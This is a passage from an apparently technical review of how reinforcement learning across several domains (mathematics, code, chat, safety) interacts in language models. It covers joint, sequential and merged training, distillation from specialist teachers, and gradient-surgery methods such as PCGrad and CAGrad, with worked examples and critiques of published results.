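| 1.5B, GRPO, all weights | 9.3 | 8.9 | 10.2 | 6.6 |
| 7B, GRPO, all weights | 6.5 | 5.6 | 7.5 | 3.3 |
| 1.5B, GRPO, LoRA | 5.8 | 4.1 | 7.0 | 4.8 |
| 1.5B, PPO, all weights | 8.3 | 5.9 | 9.5 | 5.1 |

When GRPO trained all the weights, the joint models were within one point of the specialists in ten of twelve comparisons. The largest loss was on code at 7B, where the joint model's accuracy was 39.9% and the specialist's was 42.3%. Zhu and colleagues report an uncertainty of about 2.3 points on this benchmark for the smaller model, so chance could explain this one loss. But joint training scored below separate training on code and on both science benchmarks in all four rows of the table, so it probably does reduce accuracy slightly.

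Joint training lowered scores more with LoRA, including a drop of 5.3 points on one of the science benchmarks. Sequential training with LoRA of the same rank scored slightly higher on that benchmark than training on science alone. Unless each stage had its own LoRA matrices, the matrices had enough parameters for all four tasks, so a shortage of parameters doesn't explain the drop.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that unequal gradient lengths held back the joint runs. Their training details don't give the number of steps in each run, so another possible cause is that the joint model trained on fewer problems from each task than the specialists did.

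Sequential training beat separate training on average in every row, but the same uncertainty applies to this advantage. A model that goes through four stages probably gets more training in total than a specialist, and it can also benefit from transfer. In the LoRA experiments, training on one task raised accuracy on the other three by an average of 2.3 points.

The paper's headline figures exaggerate the contrast between reinforcement learning and SFT. Zhu and colleagues report that sequential training improved performance by 24.9% with reinforcement learning and reduced it by 23.1% with SFT. These are averages of relative changes on four benchmarks. In percentage points, they correspond to a gain of about 8 and a loss of about 8. Most of the SFT decline comes from the logic puzzles, where accuracy fell from 31% to 9%, a relative loss of 71%. The relative loss on the other three benchmarks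 averaged about 7%.

The drop on logic is also hard to attribute to forgetting, because Zhu and colleagues list logic as the last of the four stages. SFT on logic alone had raised the score to 35%, so something about the earlier stages must have kept the model from learning the puzzles or from answering them in the expected form.

### What survives merging

Zhu and colleagues report that summing the separately trained weight changes retains about 95% of the specialists' performance, but the 7B model already reaches 90% before training. The sum keeps about half of the improvement from training at 7B (3.3 points of 6.5) and 71% at 1.5B.

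The near-zero cosines between the tasks' weight changes suggest that the changes act independently. If they did, and their effects were proportional to their size, the separate models' gains would predict the merged model's gain. With LoRA, accuracy on one science benchmark rose by 13.6 points after training on science, 7.6 after mathematics, 6.1 after logic and 3.8 after code. These gains total 31.1 points, but adding all four weight changes to the model raised accuracy by only 11.6. Averaging the weight changes, which reduces each to a quarter of its size, should have raised it by 7.8 points but raised it by 11.0.

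Saturation does not seem to explain this, although the four runs may have taught the model some of the same things. When Zhu and colleagues left the science change out of the sum, the other three together improved science by only 3.8 points, half as much as mathematics training alone. Combining the changes therefore removed much of the positive transfer, even though their directions were almost perpendicular. This is possible because the first-order formula for interference can fail over a whole training run.

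Further training of the merged model on only 5% of the original data repaired the damage. It raised the average improvement to 10.7 points at 1.5B and 8.0 at 7B, both above the separate runs. Even before this repair, the merged model nearly matched the specialists when both had 16 attempts per problem, so merging had apparently made correct answers less frequent without eliminating many of them.

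*Enough Is as Good as a Feast* (Ren, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested merging on five tasks, combining specialized Llama-3.1-8B models two at a time. With plain averaging, the reinforcement learning models lost 17% of their original scores and the SFT models lost 22%. A method called TIES, which discards small weight changes and resolves disagreements in sign, reduced the loss to 7.1% for reinforcement learning but only to 19% for SFT.

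Logic puzzles were again the weak point. The reinforcement learning specialist solved 85.2% of them, but the averaged model solved only 37.8% and the TIES-merged model 64.6%. Averaging two models halves each one's weight change, so a skill that needs the full change will get worse even if the other model's change doesn't interfere with it. This could also explain a result from Cai and colleagues, who used simple averaging as a baseline for Qwen-2.5-7B. The merged model scored 59.6 on mathematics but only 6.9 on chat, where the specialist had scored 47.9.

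Ren and colleagues tested whether merging harms a model because of the other task or because it disturbs the weights. They moved the weights of a mathematics model toward those of a merged mathematics and code model, and compared this with an equally large move in a random direction. The random move made little difference. The move toward the merged model hurt the model trained with SFT but not the one trained with reinforcement learning. They conclude that SFT makes the two tasks interfere.

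However, this comparison doesn't isolate the other task. Let $\tau_1$ be the weight change of the mathematics model and $\tau_2$ that of the code model. With plain averaging, the move from the mathematics model to the merged one is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\tau_1 + \tau_2) - \tau_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\tau_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\tau_1.$$

Half of the mathematics training is undone in the process, which doesn't happen with a random direction. A better control would halve $\tau_1$ and add nothing.

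Ren and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning models merge better partly because training on a model's own responses changes its weights less. On mathematics, the norm of the weight change was 6.5 after ordinary SFT, 2.36 after SFT on responses sampled from the original model, and 0.78 after reinforcement learning. They also argue that learning from both correct and incorrect responses makes the updates less biased.

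Their remaining reason is that reinforcement learning updates shrink as the model succeeds. For a 0/1 reward, the average size of the advantage is at most $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, so it approaches zero as the success rate $p$ approaches 1. SFT, by contrast, keeps pushing the model toward the given responses even after it has learned the task. But the shrinking advantage also leaves a mastered task with almost no gradient to counter harmful updates from other tasks. In joint training, that gradient returns as soon as those updates make the model fail on the task again, but in sequential training it can't return because the task is no longer in the data.

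### One problem at a time

Training on a single problem is the limiting case, since any change in performance on other problems must come from updates for that one. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) cite that work in *ReSI-Math* as evidence that training on one problem can sometimes substantially improve reasoning, which would be strong positive interference in the terms used here.

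Cui and colleagues found smaller gains when they trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that accepts images as well as text, on a single mathematics problem for up to 700 updates, with 16 responses per update. Training on a problem chosen because the model solved it some of the time raised the model's average over four benchmarks from 53.2% to 54.2%. Training on a randomly chosen problem for the same number of updates raised it to 53.3%. They tested only one random problem, so the comparison can't establish that the selection method caused the difference. The model also scored 85.8% on MATH-500 before training, so it had less room to improve than a weaker model.

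Cui and colleagues then trained the 8B model on two more problems, one after the other, and measured success on all three with 16 responses each. The second and third problems were versions of the same geometry problem, and the first 50 updates on the second raised success on the third from 2 to 11 out of 16. Success on the first problem, which was unrelated, had reached 16 out of 16. It fell to 8 during training on the second problem and recovered to 11 during training on the third.

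They then tested whether the model could relearn the first problem. After 200 updates, its success rose from 11 to 16 out of 16. But on four versions of the geometry problem, its correct responses fell from 64 out of 64 to 23. Average accuracy on MATH-500 and a second benchmark also fell by 1.7 points. Cui and colleagues call this reverse interference, meaning that recovering one skill suppressed others.

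The timing doesn't fit that description well.

| Updates on the first problem | First problem | Four geometry versions | Development set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11/16 | 64/64 | 78.1% |
| 25 | 10/16 | 22/64 | 74.0% |
| 100 | 12/16 | 17/64 | 73.4% |
| 200 | 16/16 | 23/64 | 75.0% |

Nearly all of the loss occurred in the first 25 updates, before the first problem had improved at all. Over the remaining 175 updates, the model relearned that problem without further harm to the geometry problems. Accuracy also fell on the development set of 192 varied problems, so the damage was not specific to geometry. (Cui and colleagues had selected the starting checkpoint for its high score on this set, which would make some decline likely anyway.)

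The updates on the first problem caused the collapse, since the run contained nothing else, but training on some other problem might have done the same. When a model solves a problem almost every time, the gradient of its success rate is close to zero, so small steps for another problem should barely lower that rate at first. A collapse within 25 updates suggests large steps, perhaps because a new run resets the optimizer's running averages. Restarting from the same checkpoint with an unrelated problem, or with one of the geometry problems, would test whether the collapse depends on the choice of problem. Cui and colleagues show one relearning run and no such control.

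Their results at other model sizes show why the control is needed. The 2B model kept solving its first problem 16 times out of 16 through both later stages, but the 4B model got worse on the problems it was training on. Its success on the first problem fell from 5 to 0 out of 16 over 700 updates, while its success on a problem it had not yet trained on rose from 3 to 16. In the next stage, its success on the problem in training fell from 10 to 0 within 200 updates. Each stage used only one problem, so training on a single problem can evidently damage a model without any conflict between problems.

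Cui and colleagues also compared this sequence of three problems with joint training on a whole pool of 28 to 69 problems. Both methods used 33,600 responses in total. The sequence had the higher benchmark average at 2B (42.3% against 39.4%) and 8B (55.0% against 54.1%), but joint training did better at 4B (54.8% against 54.2%). Since the two methods trained on different sets of problems, the comparison doesn't measure negative transfer. The gaps at 4B and 8B are close to the 0.8 points that one AIME problem adds to the average.

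### Why the results differ

The type of reward may help explain why the gradient measurements disagreed, and it may matter here too, since only Cai and colleagues used a reward model. But tasks can interfere with each other even when their rewards are checkable. The stage that lowered the mathematics score to 0.9 trained instruction following, which a program can check.

Similarity between tasks probably matters more. Zhu and colleagues used four tasks that all require long reasoning, and training on one usually helped the others. They cite studies, including *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025), in which some domains benefit each other while others cause negative transfer or compete for capacity.

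The starting models also differed. Zhu and colleagues used models that already produced long reasoning in a consistent format, while Cai and colleagues used base models that had to learn a format during reinforcement learning. A later stage can easily overwrite a recently learned format, which would fit the effect of the format reward. But this can't explain why the joint run's chat performance fell on only one of two similar benchmarks.

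The evidence on model size is inconsistent. Ren and colleagues found that merging with TIES lowered the scores of reinforcement learning models on mathematics, code and instruction following by an average of 5.3% at 3 billion weights, 2.0% at 8 billion and nothing at 24 billion. These are percentages of the whole score, so the loss would look smaller in a larger model because it could do more before training. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, the larger model kept a smaller share of its gains from training and lost slightly more from joint training.

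Matching the amount of data doesn't make a joint run equivalent to a separate one. In Cai and colleagues' joint runs, each update used about 32 prompts from each domain, while a specialist's update used 64 prompts from a single domain. The joint model therefore received about twice as many updates as a specialist, with noisier gradients for each domain. Training a specialist on 32 prompts per update for the same number of epochs would show how much of the gap remains without another domain.

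## How developers arrange training across domains

Developers of released models choose among similar arrangements on a much larger scale. Their technical reports describe training on all domains in one mixed stage, training on one domain after another, and training separate specialists whose behavior they then teach to a single model. The reports show which problems developers plan around, but seldom include the control runs needed to separate gradient conflict from other reasons for choosing an arrangement.

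### One mixed stage

The Chinese company DeepSeek used a mixed stage for the model it released in December 2025. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, the company first used reinforcement learning to train a specialist for each domain, starting every specialist from the same pretrained model. The domains included mathematics, programming, logical reasoning and several kinds of agentic task, in which a model uses tools over many steps. DeepSeek then trained the final model on data generated by the specialists, followed by thousands of steps of GRPO on reasoning, agentic tasks and human preferences together.

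DeepSeek says it uses a single stage because this balances the domains and avoids catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills during later training. It reports that models trained on the specialists' data performed only marginally below the specialists, and that reinforcement learning effectively closed the gap, but it gives no figures with this claim. Closing the gap doesn't prove that mixing the domains didn't hurt performance, since the specialists might also have improved with that much extra training.

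DeepSeek also released a variant called Speciale, which it trained only on reasoning data. It describes the main model as comparable to OpenAI's GPT-5 and Speciale as better. But it also relaxed Speciale's penalty on long responses and added data and a reward method for mathematical proofs, so the gap between the two models doesn't isolate how much training on the other domains weakened reasoning.

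### One domain after another

*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA trained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters one domain at a time. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), NVIDIA trained them on human preferences (RLHF), then instruction following, mathematics, competitive programming and finally software repair. The table covers the 8B model that can answer with or without long reasoning.

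| After | Chat (ArenaHard) | Instructions (IFEval) | Mathematics (AIME 2025) | Programming (LiveCodeBench v6) | Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.0 | 70.8 | 72.8 | 56.7 | 26.1 |
| RLHF | 90.1 | 50.1 | 75.0 | 67.2 | 28.2 |
| Instruction following | 88.0 | 90.4 | 75.2 | 66.7 | 28.3 |
| Mathematics | 87.0 | 92.1 | 81.9 | 67.4 | 30.6 |
| Programming | 87.8 | 90.7 | 80.5 | 71.5 | 31.6 |
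| Software repair | 87.9 | 90.2 | 80.1 | 71.1 | 37.2 |

RLHF lowered the instruction-following score by 20.7 points. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to prompts that resembled the benchmark's, combined with a reward model whose preferences can conflict with strict constraints. This matches the kernel's prediction of harm when similar prompts have different rewarded responses. The next training stage raised the score above its level before RLHF.

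That stage could in turn lower the chat score. The program that checks instructions gives full marks to a bad summary as long as it stays under the word limit, and in early experiments this reward degraded chat quality. For the model in the table, Wang and colleagues limited the damage by training instruction following only in the mode without long reasoning. For models that always reason at length, they treated the problem as partly a fault in the reward and changed it so that a response that broke any instruction got zero, while one that met them all got 1 plus a score between 0 and 1 from the RLHF reward model.

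No score in the table fell by more than 1.4 points in any of the three later stages. Wang and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning resists forgetting because the model generates its own training responses, and so keeps sampling old behavior that still earns reward. However, the model samples only on the new domain's prompts, so a programming stage gives no practice in chat unless the two share behavior. Wang and colleagues do expect forgetting when rewards conflict sharply on similar prompts, and they removed mathematics and programming prompts from RLHF partly for this reason. In an early experiment, leaving the mathematics prompts in had lowered the AIME 2025 score by 2%, though they also suspected that the reward model scored mathematics unreliably.

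They also guarded against forgetting within a domain. After each pass through the mathematics problems, they dropped those the model had solved every time, but gave each a 1% chance of returning to the data in case the model forgot how to solve it.

Other developers report more forgetting between stages. *GLM-5* (2026), which describes a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, warns that training on different objectives in sequence can cumulatively degrade earlier skills. To counter this, Z.ai adds a final stage that uses checkpoints from the end of the earlier stages as teachers. It samples prompts from each teacher's training set, mixes them, and trains the final model to match the relevant teacher.

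NVIDIA later added a similar distillation stage in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026). Training begins with instruction following and then covers tool use, science and response format together. The model next learns from several teachers to limit performance loss, then trains on RLHF, long documents, programming and software repair. Wang and colleagues had found that putting instruction following before RLHF gave much worse results. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* also puts instruction following first, but with other stages in between, so the best order probably depends on the rest of the sequence.

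### Specialists that teach one model

The method these developers use to combine teachers is called on-policy distillation. The model being trained, the student, writes a response. A teacher chosen for the prompt's domain then computes how likely it would have been to write each token in the same place. The advantage of token $y_t$ is

$$\hat{A}_t = \log \frac{\pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

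where $\pi_T$ is the teacher, $\pi_\theta$ the student and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before $y_t$. If the student gave the token a probability of 20% and the teacher 60%, the advantage is +1.10. If the teacher gave it only 2%, the advantage is −2.30. Every token gets a signal of its own, even when the whole response is wrong.

Xiaomi adopted this method for a model with 309 billion weights. One reason given in the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) is a "see-saw" effect, in which improving one skill makes others worse. After SFT, Xiaomi trained separate teachers for search, coding, tool use, mathematics, general reasoning and safety, then distilled them into one student. A teacher could also be an SFT model or the student itself before distillation. The table shows six of the twelve benchmarks in Xiaomi's comparison.

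| Benchmark | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 50.0 | 50.0 (itself) | 54.1 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 (itself) | 86.2 |

On ten of the twelve, the student finished above its best teacher or less than a point below. Web search is a clear exception to Xiaomi's claim that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance in every domain, because the student gained only 2.9 of a possible 9.2 points. Creative writing was worse after distillation than before, which might be due to interference from the other domains. The scores above the teachers' are hard to interpret because Xiaomi by default adds the ordinary reward-based advantage to the teacher's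 signal, so the student can learn things its teachers didn't know.

DeepSeek had earlier praised its mixed reinforcement learning stage for balancing the domains, but in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) it replaced that stage entirely with distillation from more than ten specialists. DeepSeek now argues that distillation avoids the performance loss often seen with mixed reinforcement learning or with merging weights, though its explanation does not quantify that loss.

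### Distillation and the average KL

If each prompt $x$ has one teacher $\pi_{T(x)}$, the ideal form of this objective is to minimize

$$\sum_x w_x\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{T(x)}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

This is the average KL from the earlier theory, with teachers in place of tilted targets. The student therefore does penalized reinforcement learning with the teacher's implicit reward, which is the reward for which the teacher is the best policy.

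Distillation alone can't remove a conflict caused by the student's shared weights. For the two prompts with opposite rewards and one shared logit, separate teachers would each meet their target, but distilling both into one student would give the same compromise as joint reinforcement learning. Separate teachers help only if the difficulty comes from the path training takes, as with ray interference between domains, rather than from limits on what one set of weights can represent.

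A teacher is also a less exact target than the tilted policy. Its weights are a compromise among the prompts in its own domain, its training may have stopped early, and it may no longer produce some correct solutions. A student that matches the teacher perfectly has the same flaws.

Developers also have to choose which teacher the student learns from on each prompt. DeepSeek explains that the student in *DeepSeek-V4* learns from the expert relevant to the task, and its system sorts training samples by teacher. The paper's formula, however, sums over all experts without assigning prompts to them. Taken literally, it would train the student toward a weighted geometric mean of all the experts on every prompt. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) identifies the choice of teacher, its weight and the handling of conflicts between domains as decisions that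 such an update requires.

The token-level advantages of Xiaomi and Z.ai also depart from the average KL. The exact gradient for a whole response would credit each token with its own log-ratio and those of all later tokens, because an early choice affects what comes later. Xiaomi and Z.ai use only the token's own log-ratio. If student and teacher are equally likely to start with algebra, that choice gets an advantage of zero, even if the student then handles the algebra quite differently from its teacher. Matching the teachers everywhere is optimal under both formulas, but they can lead to different compromises when the student can't do that.

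Distillation also speeds up learning on prompts with little success, though less than one might expect. In the earlier example of a prompt with an initial success rate of 0.01%, ordinary reward training took about 10,000 units of time to reach 50%. With a teacher that succeeds 99% of the time, the student's logit $z$ rises at the speed

$$p(1-p)(z_T - z),$$

where $p$ is the student's success rate and $z_T$ the teacher's logit. The student reaches 50% after about 800 units. The factor $p$ is still there because the student comes first in the KL divergence. DeepSeek computes this divergence over the whole vocabulary at each position, since estimates from the sampled token alone were noisy and often made training unstable. This removes the noise of having to sample the right token, but not the factor $p$.

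*Micius-Flash* (2026) reverses the order, putting the teacher first. Each of its four teachers handles one category of task. The loss compares the teacher's and student's probabilities for each of the teacher's 32 most likely tokens and for all other tokens combined. In the example, this order makes the logit rise at speed $0.99 - p$, and the student reaches 50% after about 10 units. The compromise also stays closer to the proportions of the training data, as in the earlier comparison of the two orders. But the student in *Micius-Flash* still writes the responses, so it isn't trained on contexts it never reaches.

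### Practical reasons for the same choices

Much of Wang and colleagues' case for separate stages concerns engineering, and would hold even if the gradients did not conflict. A program can check a mathematics answer almost at once, while checking one batch of code took 1,172 seconds, or 416 seconds once they ran the checks in parallel with other work. In a mixed batch, the slow code checks would hold up training on mathematics. Separate stages also let them choose different settings for each domain, such as a limit of 12,000 tokens per response for RLHF and 44,000 to 48,000 for programming.

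Distillation lets Xiaomi replace or add a teacher without rebuilding the whole pipeline, which Xiaomi considers especially useful for agentic tasks. Z.ai no longer needs large groups of responses per prompt, because it calculates the advantage from the comparison with the teacher. But the teachers can take up a lot of memory. DeepSeek's may each have trillions of weights, which it keeps in shared storage and loads when needed. DeepSeek also saves each teacher's last internal features instead of probabilities for more than 100,000 possible tokens, and sorts the samples so that only one teacher's output layer is in a processor's memory at a time. This sorting, done only to save memory, also determines which domains' gradients are computed together.

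Some conflicts disappear when the prompt states what the developer wants. DeepSeek trained specialists for three levels of reasoning effort with different length penalties, so training can favor a short response to a question at one level and a long one at another. The final model distinguishes the levels by response format and, for the highest level, an added instruction. Wang and colleagues likewise put a marker in the prompt to switch long reasoning on or off. After the programming stage, their two-mode 8B model scored 71.5 on LiveCodeBench v6 and 80.5 on AIME 2025, while a version that always reasons at length scored 71.0 and 81.8. The two modes can therefore share weights with little loss on either benchmark.

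### Helping and refusing

No such marker separates requests a model should answer from those it should refuse. A model should answer "How do I kill a frozen process?" but refuse a similarly worded question about killing a person. Suppose the network represents the two prompts by feature vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.9. If training on the harmful request alone raises its refusal rate from 50% to 98%, the refusal rate on the harmless one rises from 2% to about 40%. Including the harmless request in training would provide a gradient that counters this rise.

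Constitutional AI (Bai et al., 2022) uses a language model to generate training data that encourages a model to follow written rules. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky et al., 2024) notes that developers have mostly used such methods for rules that should always apply, and studies feedback that applies only sometimes, such as an instruction to answer specific Python questions with code alone. With existing methods, the better a model followed the feedback where it applied, the more its behavior changed on other prompts.

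Their method uses GPT-4 to write prompts to which the feedback applies, such as a request for a queue class in Python, and similar prompts to which it doesn't, such as one asking whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing. It also takes unrelated prompts from an existing dataset. Training then favors revised responses on the first group and imitates the original model's responses on the other two. In this report's terms, prompts in those two groups have zero reward, so their tilted target is the reference policy. The model followed feedback about as well as when the feedback was placed in its prompt, and overgeneralized 30% less.

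Overgeneralization also occurred when the feedback was only in the prompt and no weights changed, so shared weights can't be its only cause. A model may misjudge where a rule applies. The method also used direct preference optimization on stored responses, so its results are only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning on fresh samples.

The fall in IFEval after RLHF is the clearest production result showing that training spread to prompts with different requirements, but IFEval measures instruction following rather than refusals. Xiaomi trained a separate teacher for safety, and Wang and colleagues included harmlessness among the aims of RLHF, but neither Xiaomi's comparison of student and teachers nor NVIDIA's scores after each stage measure refusals of harmless requests. A model could refuse more harmless requests while its mathematics and programming scores rose, so detecting such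 an increase would require testing matched harmful and harmless requests before and after each stage.

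## Methods that change how gradients are combined

Developers who train on all domains in the same batch can change how each update combines the domains' gradients. Ordinary joint training adds them. Researchers in multi-task learning, which trains one network on several tasks, have proposed rules that protect tasks the sum would harm. The rule also determines where training stops, and therefore the compromise it reaches between tasks.

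### Five rules applied to one pair of gradients

In the earlier example with gradients of unequal length, $(3, 0)$ for task A and $(-0.6, 0.8)$ for task B, a small step along the plain sum, $(2.4, 0.8)$, improves A but harms B.

GradNorm (2018) adjusts the tasks' loss weights until their weighted gradients have similar lengths. Raising an exponent above zero shifts the balance toward tasks whose losses have fallen less. If two tasks' gradients point along $(1, 0)$ and $(-0.6, 0.8)$, an exponent of zero leads to a step along $(1, 0) + (-0.6, 0.8) = (0.4, 0.8)$, which helps both tasks.

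The multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) uses the shortest vector in the convex hull of the gradients, which is the set of all their weighted averages with nonnegative weights. For this pair, the shortest vector is about $(0.14, 0.64)$. Its inner product with each gradient is 0.42, so a small step improves A and B equally.

PCGrad, the method that *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* introduced, changes gradients only when their inner product is negative. It then removes from each gradient the component that opposes the other:

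$$g_A' = g_A - \frac{\langle g_A, g_B\rangle}{\|g_B\|^2}\, g_B, \qquad g_B' = g_B - \frac{\langle g_A, g_B\rangle}{\|g_A\|^2}\, g_A.$$

The inner product of $g_A$ and $g_B$ is −1.8, so $g_A' = (3,0) + 1.8\,(-0.6, 0.8) = (1.92, 1.44)$ and $g_B' = (-0.6, 0.8) + 0.2\,(3, 0) = (0, 0.8)$. Their sum, $(1.92, 2.24)$, has inner products of 5.76 with $g_A$ and 0.64 with $g_B$, so a small step along it improves both tasks.

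Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, propose CAGrad, which looks near the average gradient $g_0$ for the step $d$ that is best for the task that gains least:

$$\max_d\; \min_i\; \langle g_i, d\rangle \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|d - g_0\| \le c\,\|g_0\|.$$

At $c = 0$ this is ordinary gradient ascent on the average, and for very large $c$ it becomes MGDA. At $c = 0.5$ the step for A and B is about $(0.82, 0.91)$.

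The table scales all five steps to length 1, since their lengths differ.

| Rule | Gain on A | Gain on B | Total | Weight on B relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 2.85 | −0.32 | 2.53 | 1 |
| GradNorm, exponent 0 | 1.34 | 0.45 | 1.79 | 3 |
| MGDA | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1.30 | 3.9 |
| PCGrad | 1.95 | 0.22 | 2.17 | 2.3 |
| CAGrad, $c = 0.5$ | 2.01 | 0.19 | 2.20 | 2.3 |

Each step is a weighted sum of the original gradients. PCGrad's, for example, is $1.2\,g_A + 2.8\,g_B$. The four rules other than the plain sum recompute the weights as training proceeds, and here they all give B more weight because its gradient is shorter. When two gradients have the same length, PCGrad gives them equal weight, so its step has the same direction as the plain sum. For $(1, 0)$ and $(-0.6, 0.8)$, PCGrad's step is 1.6 times the plain sum.

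### Where each rule stops

In the example of two prompts with opposite rewards and one shared logit, prompt A is three times as frequent as B, and the best average is at 62.2% brief answers. Training starts at 50%, where the two gradients point in opposite directions, and it stays there under PCGrad, MGDA, and GradNorm with an exponent of zero. PCGrad's projections remove both gradients completely. MGDA stops because the convex hull of the gradients contains zero, and GradNorm stops because it gives the gradients equal length, so they cancel.

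CAGrad with $c < 1$ keeps moving. With the frequency-weighted average as $g_0$, its step in this example is $(1-c)\,g_0$, so at $c = 0.5$ it approaches 62.2% at half the usual speed. In general, for a learning rate $\alpha$ that is small enough for the curvature, Liu and colleagues prove that

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \|\nabla L_0(\theta_t)\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2\,\big(L_0(\theta_0) - L_0^*\big)}{\alpha\,(1 - c^2)},$$

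where $L_0$ is the average loss and $L_0^*$ its lowest possible value. The bound does not grow with the number of steps $T$, so the gradient of the average must shrink to zero. CAGrad therefore has the same stationary points as ordinary training, though either method may end at a local optimum.

MGDA stops at every Pareto-stationary point, including any where a single task has a zero gradient. If each prompt counted as a task in GRPO without a KL penalty, a prompt whose responses all received the same reward would have a zero gradient, and MGDA would make no update at all unless it removed that prompt first. With PCGrad, that prompt would not change the other prompts' gradients.

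*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* proves that, for two tasks with convex losses and a small enough step, PCGrad reaches either the optimum of the summed loss or a point where the gradients are exactly opposite. It argues that the second outcome is unlikely in practice because gradients from small batches are noisy. The argument is sound, but noise can also remove most of PCGrad's effect. Suppose two opposite gradients have lengths 2 and 1, and each measurement adds independent noise of length 10. The measured cosine averages about −0.02, and at that value PCGrad multiplies both gradients by about 1.02, so the result is almost their plain sum.

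With a positive exponent, GradNorm can settle at a compromise between two tasks only where both losses have fallen by the same fraction. The two weighted gradients must have equal lengths to cancel, and GradNorm gives them equal lengths only at equal relative progress. The resulting compromise may be far from the best average if one task is much harder to improve.

### When projection improves on the plain sum

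Besides giving a better compromise, changing the rule may help because the plain sum can progress slowly. Liu and colleagues tested each rule with the Adam optimizer on a two-weight problem with a steep valley, using five starting points. The plain average got stuck in two of the five runs because the update jumped between the valley's walls. CAGrad, MGDA and PCGrad always reached the set of Pareto-optimal points, but where MGDA and PCGrad ended in that set depended on where they started.

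*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* gives conditions under which one PCGrad step is guaranteed to leave the loss no higher than one plain step would. The gradients must conflict strongly and differ in length, and the curvature and step size must both be large. The requirement on the cosine between the gradients is hard to meet in language models. Even if one gradient is 5.7 times as long as the other, the largest ratio that Wu and colleagues measured in GRPO, the cosine must be below about −0.57. At a cosine of −0.02, one gradient would have to be about 200 times as long as the other.

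The required step is also at least twice the largest step that the convergence proof allows. Ordinary gradient descent may already overshoot with a step that large, so a lower learning rate might solve the same problem. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so PCGrad can help when they don't hold. The paper reports an improvement of more than 30 percentage points on multi-task reinforcement learning problems outside language modeling.

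### The case for the plain sum

Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, dispute such results. Unitary scalarization means minimizing the unweighted sum of the task losses. They found that, when combined with regularization and stabilization techniques standard in single-task training, it matched or outperformed the specialized methods in popular supervised and reinforcement learning settings, while requiring less memory, running time and programming effort.

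They also suggest that many of the specialized methods work partly as regularizers, restraining training in ways that may help a model generalize. PCGrad does this to an extreme in the shared logit example, where it keeps the policy at the reference. In a language model, a larger $\beta$, a lower learning rate or fewer steps can also keep the policy close to the reference. A method that improves on ordinary joint training may therefore do so because it restrains training rather than because it resolves conflict.

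The plain sum is an even stronger baseline when the task weights are chosen separately. In the worked example, PCGrad takes the same step as a sum in which B counts 2.3 times as much as A. If the best weights stay roughly constant during training, the developer could find them with a few trial runs and would never need to compare gradients.

However, a fixed weight can't respond when a task falls behind halfway through a run. Some Pareto-optimal policies also don't maximize any weighted average, as in the example with scores of $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.4, 0.4)$. And the search for good weights takes many more runs as tasks are added. With nine tasks, fixing one task's weight and trying three values for each of the others would take 6,561 runs. But a search over two or three domains is feasible, and most tests in language models involve no more than that.

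### Surgery on mathematics and chat

Cai and colleagues applied PCGrad to the two models on which they had found conflict between mathematics and chat. Their variant, Modular Gradient Surgery, applies the projection separately in each module of the network, such as one layer's attention block. A conflict in one module then doesn't alter the update in the others, and it is detected even if the gradients agree elsewhere. The table compares both versions with ordinary mixing on 11 benchmarks, where "general" covers knowledge and logic.

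| Model | Update | Mathematics | Chat | Instructions | General | All 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Plain mixing | 34.1 | 23.4 | 20.7 | 23.7 | 25.9 |
| | Whole-model surgery | 37.3 | 28.5 | 22.9 | 29.4 | 30.1 |
| | Modular surgery | 33.5 | 32.8 | 23.0 | 29.3 | 30.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Plain mixing | 58.9 | 38.0 | 22.1 | 36.5 | 40.4 |
| | Whole-model surgery | 58.7 | 49.4 | 25.6 | 36.8 | 44.2 |
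| | Modular surgery | 60.0 | 50.6 | 28.2 | 35.3 | 44.9 |

Whole-model and modular gradient surgery both beat plain mixing by about four points, but the modular version scores only 0.1 points higher than the whole-model version on Llama and 0.7 points higher on Qwen. On Llama, modular surgery slightly lowers the mathematics average, and whole-model surgery scores 3.8 points higher on mathematics.

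Much of the improvement on Qwen comes from AlpacaEval, where the win rate rises from 26.2% with plain mixing to 59.3% with modular surgery. This contributes 3.0 of the 4.5 points gained in the overall average. The other chat benchmarks improve much less, by 1.2 points on WildBench and 3.5 on creative writing. On Llama, whole-model surgery raises the AlpacaEval score from 21.5 to 48.3 but lowers the WildBench score from 15.0 to 2.3. Both benchmarks test open-ended conversation, so the AlpacaEval gains may reflect style or format more than a general ability to chat.

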